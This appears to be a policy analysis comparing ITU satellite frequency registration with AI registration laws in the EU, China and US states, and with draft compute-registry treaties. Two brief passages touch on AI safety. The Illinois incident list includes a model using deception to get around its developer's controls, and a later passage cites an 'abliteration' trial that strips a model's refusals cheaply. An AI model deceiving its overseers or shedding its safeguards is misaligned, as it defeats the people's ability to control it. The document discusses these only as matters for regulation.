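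Resolution 35 also doesn't cover bands below 10.7 GHz. According to de Selding's *E-Space registers 116,640-satellite C-band network with ITU through France*, the constellation that E-Space filed for in June 2023, with 810 orbital planes, would use only C-band, roughly 4 to 8 GHz. If the rules stay as they are, one satellite in mid-2030 would apparently secure the entire filing, with no further steps required. This is an inference from the list of bands, and E-Space may have chosen C-band for reasons unrelated to this gap.

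The 2027 conference can deal with such gaps under a standing agenda item on coordination and notification (APT 2024). The Board has asked for studies on what further information states should supply about constellations. More information would help, but the record so far suggests that requiring proof of deployment works better than requiring more paperwork. The 10 per cent step has caught filings that the one-satellite rule let through. Its main fault is that it can come as late as nine years after the filing.

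States could require more than one satellite at the end of the seventh year, such as 1 per cent of the constellation. For CTC-1 that would mean 967 satellites by the end of 2032. States could also extend Resolution 35 to C-band. Those that already have large constellations on file would probably resist either change unless it applied only to new filings.

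## AI registration that already exists in law

Companies that develop or offer AI already have to file information with the authorities in the European Union, China and several American states. They file with the government of a place where they do business, and other developers don't have to change their plans, whereas for radio frequencies a national government files with an international office and other governments must then take its entry into account. California's requirements and most of the European and Chinese ones were in force in December 2026. Registration in New York and Illinois becomes compulsory on 1 January 2027.

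### Models and systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates two filing duties. One covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms build products on. The other covers AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants.

Under Article 52, the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must notify the European Commission. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose such a risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must give notice within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that it will. Developers reserve chips months ahead, so they can learn this before training begins. The run calculated earlier, with 10,000 chips working for 100 days, would pass 10²⁵ FLOP after about 11.6 days, but its developer would know this from the plan, so the two weeks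 would start before then.

The notification therefore comes close to declaring a training run, but it is still tied to the European market. Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers that place models on the European market, wherever they are established. A company that trains a model in Texas and never offers it in Europe would generally have nothing to notify.

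The notice must include information showing that the model meets the condition. The provider may also argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects this argument, the provider has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Commission can also classify a model on its own initiative, and it must publish a list of the models classified as posing systemic risk, without revealing trade secrets. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models, including those that fail to file a notice, up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

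Article 49 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to register themselves and their systems in an EU database before putting the systems on the market. The requirement covers uses listed in an annex, such as recruitment, school admissions and credit scoring. An entry describes what the system is for, what data it uses, roughly how it works and in which countries it is available. Public bodies that use such systems must register too. Anyone can read the database, except for a closed section on policing, migration and border control. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead.

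The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended this part of the act before it had much effect. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), and moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The new date for the listed uses is 2 December 2027, so the database will probably contain few compulsory entries before then. The later date, 2 August 2028, is for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices, which the registration duty does not cover.

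The legislators also disagreed about who should have to register. Article 6(3) allows a provider to decide that its system is not high-risk even though it belongs to a listed area, for instance because it only does a narrow preparatory task, but the provider must still register it. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal briefing with the same title as the regulation, the Commission proposed dropping this duty, and Parliament and Council both restored it with a shorter form. Recital 22 of the regulation describes registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

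Requiring a provider that exempts itself to register makes sense, because that is the provider an authority most needs to know about. The provider has to document its reasons, but a national authority can ask to see them only if it knows the system exists. The entry is only a claim for others to check.

### Filing numbers in China

China's rules on filing algorithms depend on the audience a service can influence and contain no compute threshold. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview of Chinese AI law from the law firm Han Kun, describes the requirements. The rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, cover services that generate, personalise, rank, filter or dispatch, from short-video feeds to search results and online shopping. The rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, cover artificial text, speech, music, images and virtual people. Under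 both, a provider must file its algorithm if the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", which roughly means it can shape what many people read, discuss or do. The deep synthesis rules also require filing by firms that supply the technology to such services.

A provider files with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, within ten working days of starting the service. The filing includes the provider's name, the type of algorithm, the field of use and a report in which the provider assesses its own algorithm. The regulator publishes part of the filing and issues a number, which the provider must display on its website or app. App stores must check that deep synthesis apps have completed the filing, and must refuse or remove apps that break the rules.

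Since 2023, China has had a further procedure for generative AI services. Providers apply through the local cyberspace authority, which reviews a security assessment, and in practice they wait for the result before opening the service to the public. The procedure is legally a filing, but it works much like a licence. Firms whose product directly calls a model that someone else has already filed go through a lighter local registration.

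By the end of 2025, 748 generative services had completed national filing and local regulators had registered 435 applications, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Of these, 446 services and 330 applications were added in 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) counts another 48 services and 46 applications for January and February 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's notice for March and April adds 72 and 49, bringing the totals to 868 services and 530 applications by the end of April 2026.

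These figures count only services offered to the public, and one developer may offer several. The 2023 measures do not apply to firms and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a laboratory could complete a very large training run without filing anything under the measures.

### The American plan to report training runs

The United States once came closer than any other country to a register of training runs. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, the most powerful models. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations in training. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for national registers, reported that no existing model had crossed it by September 2024. Companies would report their current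 and planned training, how they protected it, who held the resulting weights, and how the model performed when testers tried to make it misbehave. Owners of large computing clusters would report each cluster's location and computing power.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to require regular reports. Each quarter, an American company would have had to notify the bureau of any training run above 10²⁶ operations that it was conducting or planned to conduct within six months. It would also have had to report if it was acquiring, or planned to acquire within six months, a cluster whose machines were connected at more than 300 gigabits per second and could in theory perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. The bureau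 would then have sent the company questions to answer within 30 days and kept the answers confidential.

At its theoretical maximum speed, a cluster of that size would perform 10²⁶ operations in 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real clusters run well below their maximum, so a month is more realistic. Someone who knew the location of every such cluster would therefore have known most of the places where a company could carry out a reportable run in a reasonable time. Like a radio notice, the proposal would have tied a declared activity to a known place and often a future date, though only the American government would have seen the information.

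President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the department never made the rule final. A later executive order set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models. That order sets no compute threshold and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models the scheme covers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Illinois law uses the same 10²⁶ threshold as the 2023 order, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

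### Disclosure statements in New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating in the state. An amendment signed on 27 March 2026 gave it the same thresholds as California's law, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that these totals include the revenue of affiliated companies and the computation used for later modifications. The 100-day run described earlier, at 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would fall below the computation threshold, but another 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks) would raise the total to 1.06 × 10²⁶, which is above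 it.

The registration duty is in section 1428, which the New York State Senate published as *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). From 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and pays its share of the cost of supervision. The statement gives the company's names, its main address and its offices in the state. A privately held company also lists everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it or has done so in the past five years. A listed company names only holders of 50 per cent or more. The statement also names three contacts, one of whom must deal with official inquiries.

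The section does not require a company to identify any of its models. A developer with ten frontier models files the same kinds of details as a developer with one, unless the responsible office uses its power to ask for more. That office, known as DIGIT, is part of the Department of Financial Services and publishes a list of the companies that have filed, without their contacts. Developers must renew their statements every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes owners. The ownership rule would cover the sale of a model but probably not the sale of a copy of its weights.

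New York has opened its registration portal, and OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that must use it, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. A company that fails to file faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company covered. Other breaches of the act can cost up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The state may also take enforcement action against companies that do not register, though a spokesperson declined to explain how. The ban on operating without a statement is probably the greater threat, since a large company would find it hard to explain to customers and investors why it was openly breaking the law to avoid filing a short form.

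Illinois enacted almost the same section in 2026. Section 18 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, requires a statement with the same contents and sets the same daily penalty, but the statement goes to the state's emergency management agency and must be renewed every year. Neither state accepts a statement filed with the other, so developers must file in both. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a template that California, New York and Illinois now share. According to Crowell & Moring, all three laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which in practice means every major developer in the world.

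### Reports without registration in California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a model. It does not require developers to register. New York's requirements for both documents are identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Transparency reports in Illinois have the same purpose. They give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions, and larger developers add summaries of their risk assessments. The reports need not include the amount of compute.

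The closest equivalent in these laws to a register entry for a model is the transparency report, which each developer publishes on its own website. No state has to collect the reports. New York will have an official list of developers, but its authorities will have to visit the developers' websites to see which models they have released. That is manageable while only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations, but analysts cited by Crowell & Moring expect about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

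The states do collect reports when something goes wrong. In California these go to the Office of Emergency Services, as the law firm Jones Walker notes, and the developer has 15 days. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, and where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury Illinois allows only 24. The Illinois act defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or injury;
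- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as help with a biological weapon, that has become real;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test meant to provoke it, in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe.

Members of the public can also report incidents in Illinois and, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, in New York.

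Large developers in all three states must also send the authorities regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. These may be the only filings from which a state learns anything about a model before its release. Illinois restricts access to officials with a specific need to know and exempts these summaries and the incident reports from its freedom of information law. It also requires yearly independent audits, which begin on 1 January 2028 under the act. The Paypers reports that the Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027.

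### The registry design of 2024

Most of these American provisions came after McKernon and colleagues had proposed a fuller register. They argued that governments had less insight into AI than into food, drugs, chemicals or nuclear materials, where registration is routine. The EU, for example, requires suppliers to register chemicals they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year. Their simplest example was corporate registration, which requires a company to name an agent to receive legal papers, so that anyone with a claim against it knows whom to serve. New York's list of contacts does much the same for AI developers.

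They proposed that each developer register its most capable models with its national government before public release and confirm or update the entries twice a year. The threshold would be just above the models of 2024, so that the register captured the next generation without a rush of paperwork for existing ones. Besides compute, they wanted thresholds for the number of parameters and the amount of training data, and special attention to models for dangerous fields such as biotechnology. An entry would describe:

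- the developer, and whether the model's weights are openly available;
- the model's size, architecture and functions;
- the compute, data and hardware used to develop it;
- the security measures that protect it;
- the results of the developer's tests, and how it monitors the model after release.

They deliberately left out any licence or mandatory safety standard. They reasoned that regulators did not yet know which tests or precautions worked, so a licence would slow developers down while enforcing rules of uncertain value. A register, they argued, would give governments the knowledge to make better rules later. They acknowledged that developers might see the register as the first step towards heavier regulation, which would give them a reason not to report. They also saw a risk of the register leaking trade secrets or dangerous techniques.

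Later laws adopted parts of this design. The American states chose a threshold that no model had crossed in 2024, and New York and Illinois do not judge an applicant's merits before accepting its statement. Their duty goes further than the design in one respect, since it applies to developing a model and not only to releasing it. But their statements cover only the design's first item, the developer's identity. Information on tests and security is in separate public documents, which the developer may redact, and publishing it does not by itself make it easy for officials to compare. The EU comes closer on content, because providers of general-purpose models must keep documentation on architecture, parameters, training data and compute, though most of it goes to the Commission only on request.

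McKernon and colleagues expected fines to matter less than lost sales. They wanted business users to verify that a model was registered before using it, so that an unregistered developer would lose customers. None of the three state laws contains such a duty. When they wrote, China already required app stores to make similar checks. McKernon and colleagues also proposed fines set as a share of turnover. The EU sets fines this way, but New York's daily penalty is the same for a company with revenue of $500 million and one with $50 billion.

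They also recommended that national registers use compatible forms and perhaps recognise each other's entries, so that developers would not have to register repeatedly. In the EU, one notification to the Commission serves the whole Union. Governments elsewhere have done little to avoid repeated registration. Illinois lets a developer comply with an equivalent federal law instead, if the state designates one, but does not extend this option to the laws of other countries or states.

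### What filing gives the developer

None of these laws gives a filer a right against another developer. If one company registers in New York in December 2026 and a rival begins training a similar model there in 2027, the rival must file its own statement, but it does not have to consult the first company, avoid its field or accept any disadvantage for coming later. The first company's filing date only proves that it filed on time.

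The first company could not even use the act to stop a rival that never filed. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, the New York law creates no private right of action, so private parties cannot sue over a breach. Section 25 of the Illinois act also rules out such suits. Only the state can enforce the duty. A holder of a radio assignment cannot take a foreign operator to court under the Radio Regulations either, but its government can rely on the entry to demand that the interference stop.

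Filing grants permission to do business, or at least removes one obstacle to it. This is clearest in China, where a generative service without a completed filing risks removal from the market. A filed service benefits when the regulator removes an unfiled competitor, but it is not entitled to that benefit. In Europe and the American states, filing is one of many conditions for operating lawfully. California's reports are duties that come with being a frontier developer and do not authorise anything.

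Paper satellites have no obvious counterpart under these laws, because a company would gain nothing by notifying the Commission of a model it did not intend to train, and would attract attention and possibly further duties. Companies instead have an incentive to stay below a threshold or outside a definition. This is presumably why New York and Illinois count the revenue of affiliates and the computation used in fine-tuning, which companies could otherwise easily move elsewhere.

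The laws also bind companies but apply little to governments. The Illinois act defines a "person" to include only nongovernmental organisations, so a government laboratory can't be a frontier developer under it. The EU's act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In the ITU, governments file for their own stations as well as private ones, although they keep their freedom over military radio. An international register that combined the present national lists would miss the models that governments develop for themselves.

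The table compares the AI duties with the Master Register. "Lawful business" means that filing is required to operate and gives the filer no rights against others.

| Duty | Who files | Trigger | Contents | When | Who sees it | What the filer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Master Register | A state's administration | Possible interference across borders, or a wish for recognition | Position or orbit, frequencies, power, antennas | Usually before first use | All administrations | Other states must take the assignment into account |
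| EU notification of models | Provider | Training above 10²⁵ FLOP | Proof that the model meets the condition | Within two weeks of meeting or expecting to meet it | Commission; the public sees a list of models | Lawful business, with extra duties |
| EU database of systems | Provider; public bodies that use the system | A listed high-risk use, even if the provider claims an exemption | Purpose of the system and, for high-risk systems, data and basic logic | Before sale; high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 | The public, except for a closed section | Lawful business |
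| China, algorithms | Service provider; some technology suppliers | Influence on public opinion | Name, field, type of algorithm, self-assessment | Within ten working days of launch | Regulator; the public sees part | Lawful business and a filing number |
| China, generative AI | Service provider | The same influence, through a generative service | Security assessment | In practice, before public launch | Regulator; the public sees a list | Lawful business |
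| New York | Large frontier developer | Model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Names, addresses, owners, contacts | By 1 January 2027, then every two years | DIGIT; the public sees a list of filers | Lawful business |
| Illinois | Large frontier developer | As in New York | As in New York | From 1 January 2027, then yearly | Emergency management agency; the public sees a list of filers | Lawful business |
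| California | Frontier developer; large ones for risk summaries | A safety incident, or internal use of a model | Incident report or risk summary | Within 15 days for incidents; normally quarterly for summaries | Office of Emergency Services | Nothing beyond compliance |
| US proposed rule of 2024, never in force | American company | A current or planned run above 10²⁶ operations, or a large cluster | Notice, then answers on training, security and tests | Quarterly | Commerce Department | Nothing beyond compliance |

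## What an international AI register would record

Laws already in force differ in what they require companies to file. The EU asks about models and finished systems, China about algorithms and services, and New York and Illinois about the developer. Governments setting up an international register would have to settle this first, because they can compare entries only if the entries describe the same kind of thing.

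Choosing what to record was easier for radio than it would be for AI. The values listed in Appendix 4 of the Radio Regulations identify a station and let an engineer abroad estimate its signal. They also keep their meaning over time, since a 100-watt transmitter will reach as far in 2035 as it does in 2027.

Nobody has a comparable list for AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt work towards AI far beyond human ability. They would prefer to limit training by what the resulting system can do, but concede that nobody can confidently predict this beforehand, so they use compute as a proxy that is at least available.

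An entry could describe a planned training run, a finished model, a computing cluster or a developer. The proposals for AI do not compare these to a frequency assignment, so the comparison is an inference from the radio rules.

### The planned training run

Like a frequency assignment, a planned training run is decided on before it begins and has a place, a starting date and an expected length. Scher and colleagues define a training run broadly, as any computation that optimises a model's parameters (the weights and similar numbers), so later fine-tuning also counts.

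The main value in such an entry would be compute. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on models made by continued training, uses two methods from an annex on the EU's AI Act. One multiplies the number of chips *N*, the running time *L* in seconds, the peak speed *H* of each chip, and the share *U* of that speed which the chips actually reach:

C = N × L × H × U

One stage of training in the report used 16 chips for 10,674 seconds, with a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and a *U* of 0.30, which comes to 1.15 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The other method starts from the design of the model, where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data:

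C ≈ 6 × P × D

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025). The formula gives 6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A developer knows most of these figures when it plans the run, so a declaration could include both estimates, and the office in charge could ask about any discrepancy. The form would need definitions as careful as those in Appendix 4. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only a small part of them for any one token. If an official put the total into the formula, it would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP and move the model from below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ to well above it.

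Even an accurate compute figure predicts a model's abilities less reliably than a transmitter's power predicts the strength of its signal. DeepSeek-V3 used roughly a tenth of the compute of OpenAI's GPT-4, yet it scored within about ten percentage points of the later GPT-4o on a combined quality measure. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, two years after a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, developers could match the resulting model's abilities with about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

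Critics of compute thresholds add that the link between compute and ability is only an observed regularity, which may not last. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the measures that might supplement or replace compute. The number of parameters mostly tracks compute. There is no standard way to measure the quality of training data or to quantify a model's architecture. The campaign group PauseAI wants to include abilities expected to exceed GPT-4's, but admits that they are hard to predict. Compute is still used largely because the alternatives are harder to record on a form.

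Some models gain much of their ability after the first training run. The developer of the larger Thomson model counted 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP over all its stages of training and concluded that the model was far below the EU's threshold. That total evidently excludes the original training of the base model. Scher and colleagues would ban any further training of an existing model beyond 10²³ FLOP, so if the stages counted as one run, the total would be more than four times their limit. An entry would have to name the model a run starts from, and the rules would have to specify whether to add the earlier compute, which a developer building on someone else's model may not know.

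Compute is also a poor guide to what a small model can do if it learned from a larger one. In distillation, a developer has the large model answer millions of questions and then trains the small one to imitate the answers. Training a small model with 20 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, well under the European and American thresholds, though the model may inherit much of the larger model's skill. That figure leaves out the compute used to produce the answers, which Scher and colleagues' definition does not count as training because it changes no parameters. The form could ask for the name of the larger model, but a developer that had collected the answers through a competitor's paid service would have good reason to leave that field blank.

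### The finished model

An entry for a finished model can include things that nobody knows when training begins, such as test results and the release date. Such an entry also suits a register meant for identification.

Deciding what counts as one model is difficult. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps public data on AI models, does not count the many variants of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B separately. It also counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Counting this way is sensible for statistics, but a supervisor might want separate entries for V3 and R1, because the further training could have given R1 abilities that V3 lacked.

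Llama 3.1 is also an example of a model with published weights, which anyone can copy and alter. *Thomson* lists a trial of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse requests. The trial used eight chips for 15 minutes, or 4.86 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is about one two-thousandth of the 10²² FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would begin to monitor training, so a change that matters to a supervisor can be among those that need the least compute. A compute threshold low enough to catch it would also catch hobbyists.

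The register could store a digital fingerprint calculated from the published weights. This would identify exact copies, but altering a single weight produces a different fingerprint, so the entry for an open model could show who released it but not who has changed it since. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them openly available. They do not think anyone can stop people from using the open ones, and they would forbid only large modifications.

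A product built from several models raises another problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that powerful systems now combine several models with other software, and that their abilities depend increasingly on this "scaffolding" and on the computing power used to run them. An office assistant, for example, might use one model to plan the work, another to read documents and a third to write code. If each took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, none would reach the EU's threshold, but their sum, 1.8 × 10²⁵, would exceed it. It is doubtful that this sum means anything. The supplier could also replace one of the models overnight without customers noticing.

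### The computing cluster

Of the four candidates, the cluster is physically the most like a radio station. It stays in one place for years, its owner knows its capacity, and the largest clusters are hard to hide because of their size and power consumption.

Scher and colleagues measure capacity in H100-equivalents. One unit is the speed of an Nvidia H100 chip, 989 trillion operations per second at a common level of precision. They would register any set of chips above 16 units if the chips are in the same place, work together on a job, or have links between machines faster than 25 gigabits per second. Sets with an equivalent amount of memory would also count, even if their chips are slower. Sixteen units cost about $500,000 in 2025.

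The 16-chip threshold for declaring a set was chosen to fit the limits on training. Under realistic but optimistic assumptions, 16 chips would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring starts, and two years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban starts. Someone with a smaller, undeclared set could therefore carry out a run that needed reporting, but would find a forbidden one impractical. Developers could avoid this kind of threshold by splitting work across small sites.

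An entry for a cluster reveals little about how the cluster is used. The same chips can train a new model in March and answer customers' questions in April. Many developers also rent their chips, so the owner is often not the user. *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management*, a proposal from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, addresses both problems by having owners report whom they give access to and for what purpose.

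Progress in algorithms also affects this unit. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, the cluster that can produce it shrinks from 16 chips to about five after one year, and to less than one after three. Scher and colleagues use this to argue for restricting research as well as chips. Without such restrictions, the register's limit would have to fall until it covered ordinary computers, or the register would miss more each year.

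### How many models will pass a threshold

A fixed compute threshold captures more models each year as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. According to Epoch AI, only two models had used more than 10²³ FLOP in 2020, but developers released over 40 such models in 2023.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how this would continue. They assumed that the compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and that 40 per cent of it would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. They also assumed that developers would keep dividing training compute between large and small models as they had from 2017 to 2023. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions. The table gives the median number of models above each threshold, counting all earlier releases, and the range that contained 90 per cent of the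 results.

| Training compute | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10²⁷ FLOP | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within the predicted range. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, but it is weaker than that because they had fitted the method to data that included those years.

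Later counts are a fairer test, and they are consistent with the forecast so far. An Epoch AI list that runs to mid-2025 has 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 that might belong there. That already put the total within the forecast's range for the end of 2025, and possibly above its median. Above 10²⁶ FLOP, the list has only two models with a numerical estimate, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and it marks the second as speculative. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run. No model was therefore known to have passed 10²⁷ FLOP, which the forecast allows for.

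The figures that Crowell & Moring quotes, about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, evidently come from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which gives a plausible range of 10 to 80 for 2027. These numbers are close to Kumar and Manning's, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both forecasts extrapolate from Epoch AI's database of notable models.

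That database leaves out many smaller models. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10²³ FLOP, and only 156 of them met its test of notability. Neither forecast counts companies that modify someone else's model. A register that started at 10²² FLOP, as Scher and colleagues propose, would probably receive many hundreds of declarations a year. The ITU's Bureau already handles more filings than that, since a single circular can cover thousands of terrestrial notices. But it can check those notices against a table, while a person would have to assess each training run.

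Outsiders' estimates cannot replace declarations, at least not near a compute threshold. When a developer publishes no figure, Epoch AI sometimes infers the compute from the model's test scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 7.9 × 10²⁴, which would have wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold.

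Kumar and Manning also examined a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, so the regulator's workload would hardly change from year to year. They note that the choice between a fixed and a moving threshold depends on whether a model is dangerous because of its absolute size or because it is ahead of the others. If absolute size is the danger, a moving threshold would release models from supervision just because someone else had trained a bigger one.

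A moving threshold also depends on everyone knowing the size of the largest training run so far, which a developer might keep secret. A company planning a run could not be sure whether the rule would still cover it when training began. The Radio Regulations deal with a similar uncertainty by fixing the date whose rules apply, and an AI register could use the threshold in force on the day of the declaration.

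### The case for registering developers

In a paper written before Ball joined the White House's science and technology office, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should focus on large AI developers more than on models or their uses. Their main example of a bad trigger for regulation is SB 1047, a vetoed 2024 California bill that would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Critics objected that this threshold would cover far more than frontier models as compute got cheaper, and legislators later added a condition that training cost at least $100 million.

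They propose to look at the company instead, for instance at how much it spends each year on AI research or compute. American law already works this way in finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly. They estimate that only five to ten American firms build frontier systems, so these firms are easy to identify. They add that rules for a company can also address dangers not tied to a particular model, for example by covering how it handles new algorithmic secrets and monitors employees who might sabotage safety systems.

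Supporters of compute thresholds reply that the threshold is only an "initial filter", a phrase Scholefield and colleagues take from Heim and Koessler. It identifies models for closer examination, which then assesses how dangerous they are. Compute suits this purpose because it tends to rise with ability, and because the chips are physical objects from a few suppliers. The threshold can also change. One draft treaty provides for a review at least once a year, and Heim and Koessler would revise it as often as every couple of months.

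The filter answers only part of the objection, since it still misses capable models trained with little compute. But a spending trigger would miss many of the same models, because a developer that needs little compute usually spends less as well. Using the developer as the unit of registration has further drawbacks for an international register. Governments would have to compare company accounts drawn up under different rules, and a state laboratory or military programme may publish no accounts. An entry that covers only the company can also leave out its models. New York's disclosure statement, for example, does not have to name any.

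Ball and Ramakrishnan want to keep some rules for models as part of a wider regime. Registration could follow the same pattern. A developer's name, address and government rarely change, so registering the developer is a good way to record whom to contact, but it is nearly useless for describing what is going on in its data centres.

### Months instead of years

A satellite filing can last seven years before anyone has to launch, which suits satellites that take years to build and may work for fifteen. The 100-day training run used as an example earlier would end before the Bureau's four-month deadline for publishing a coordination request. At the Bureau's actual 2026 pace of about 14 months, a developer could complete four such runs in a row before publication.

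A seven-year filing would also mean little by its end. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold each year, it falls by a factor of 3⁷, or 2,187, over seven years. An ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP on the day of filing would then take about 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than the lowest threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft. The trend may well not last seven years, but even half that time would make the original figure misleading.

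An AI declaration would therefore have to be short-lived. The American rule proposed in 2024 covered plans for the next six months, which seems about right for a training run. Clusters change more slowly. Scher and colleagues ask for their list of clusters to be updated at least every 90 days, and for 14 days' notice before anyone moves chips.

Developers also make changes during a training run. A radio administration has to notify the ITU of changes to a station, but the same rule for training would stop work every time an engineer adjusted a setting. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, the technical body approves a set of small modifications in advance, and the state reports them when they happen.

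### What the draft agreements would have states declare

Scher and colleagues' draft combines two of the units, with states declaring training runs under Article IV and clusters under Article V. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is very similar. It appears on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book about the danger of superintelligence. Its drafters call it illustrative and admit that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. CFG's Global Compute Registry would cover clusters and their users. The G7 countries would help to found it, and any state could join.

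| Proposal | Unit | Smallest size covered | Contents | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, Article IV | Training run | 10²² FLOP | Code, data, estimated compute | Before the start; needs written approval |
| Scher and colleagues, Article V | Cluster | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Location, chip types and numbers, serial numbers, connections | Within 120 days, then at least every 90 days |
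| If Anyone Builds It, Article IV | Training run | 10²² FLOP | Code, estimated compute | Before the start; silence for 30 days counts as approval |
| CFG | Cluster and its users | "Large-scale" clusters | Location, capacity, transfers, users' identity and purpose | No schedule |

Both draft treaties forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP, with possible exceptions for fields such as medicine and self-driving cars. Declaration is compulsory only in a band below these limits. The treaties are licensing schemes because a state must wait for permission. Under the Radio Regulations, by contrast, a state can insist on an entry in the register despite an unfavourable interference finding.

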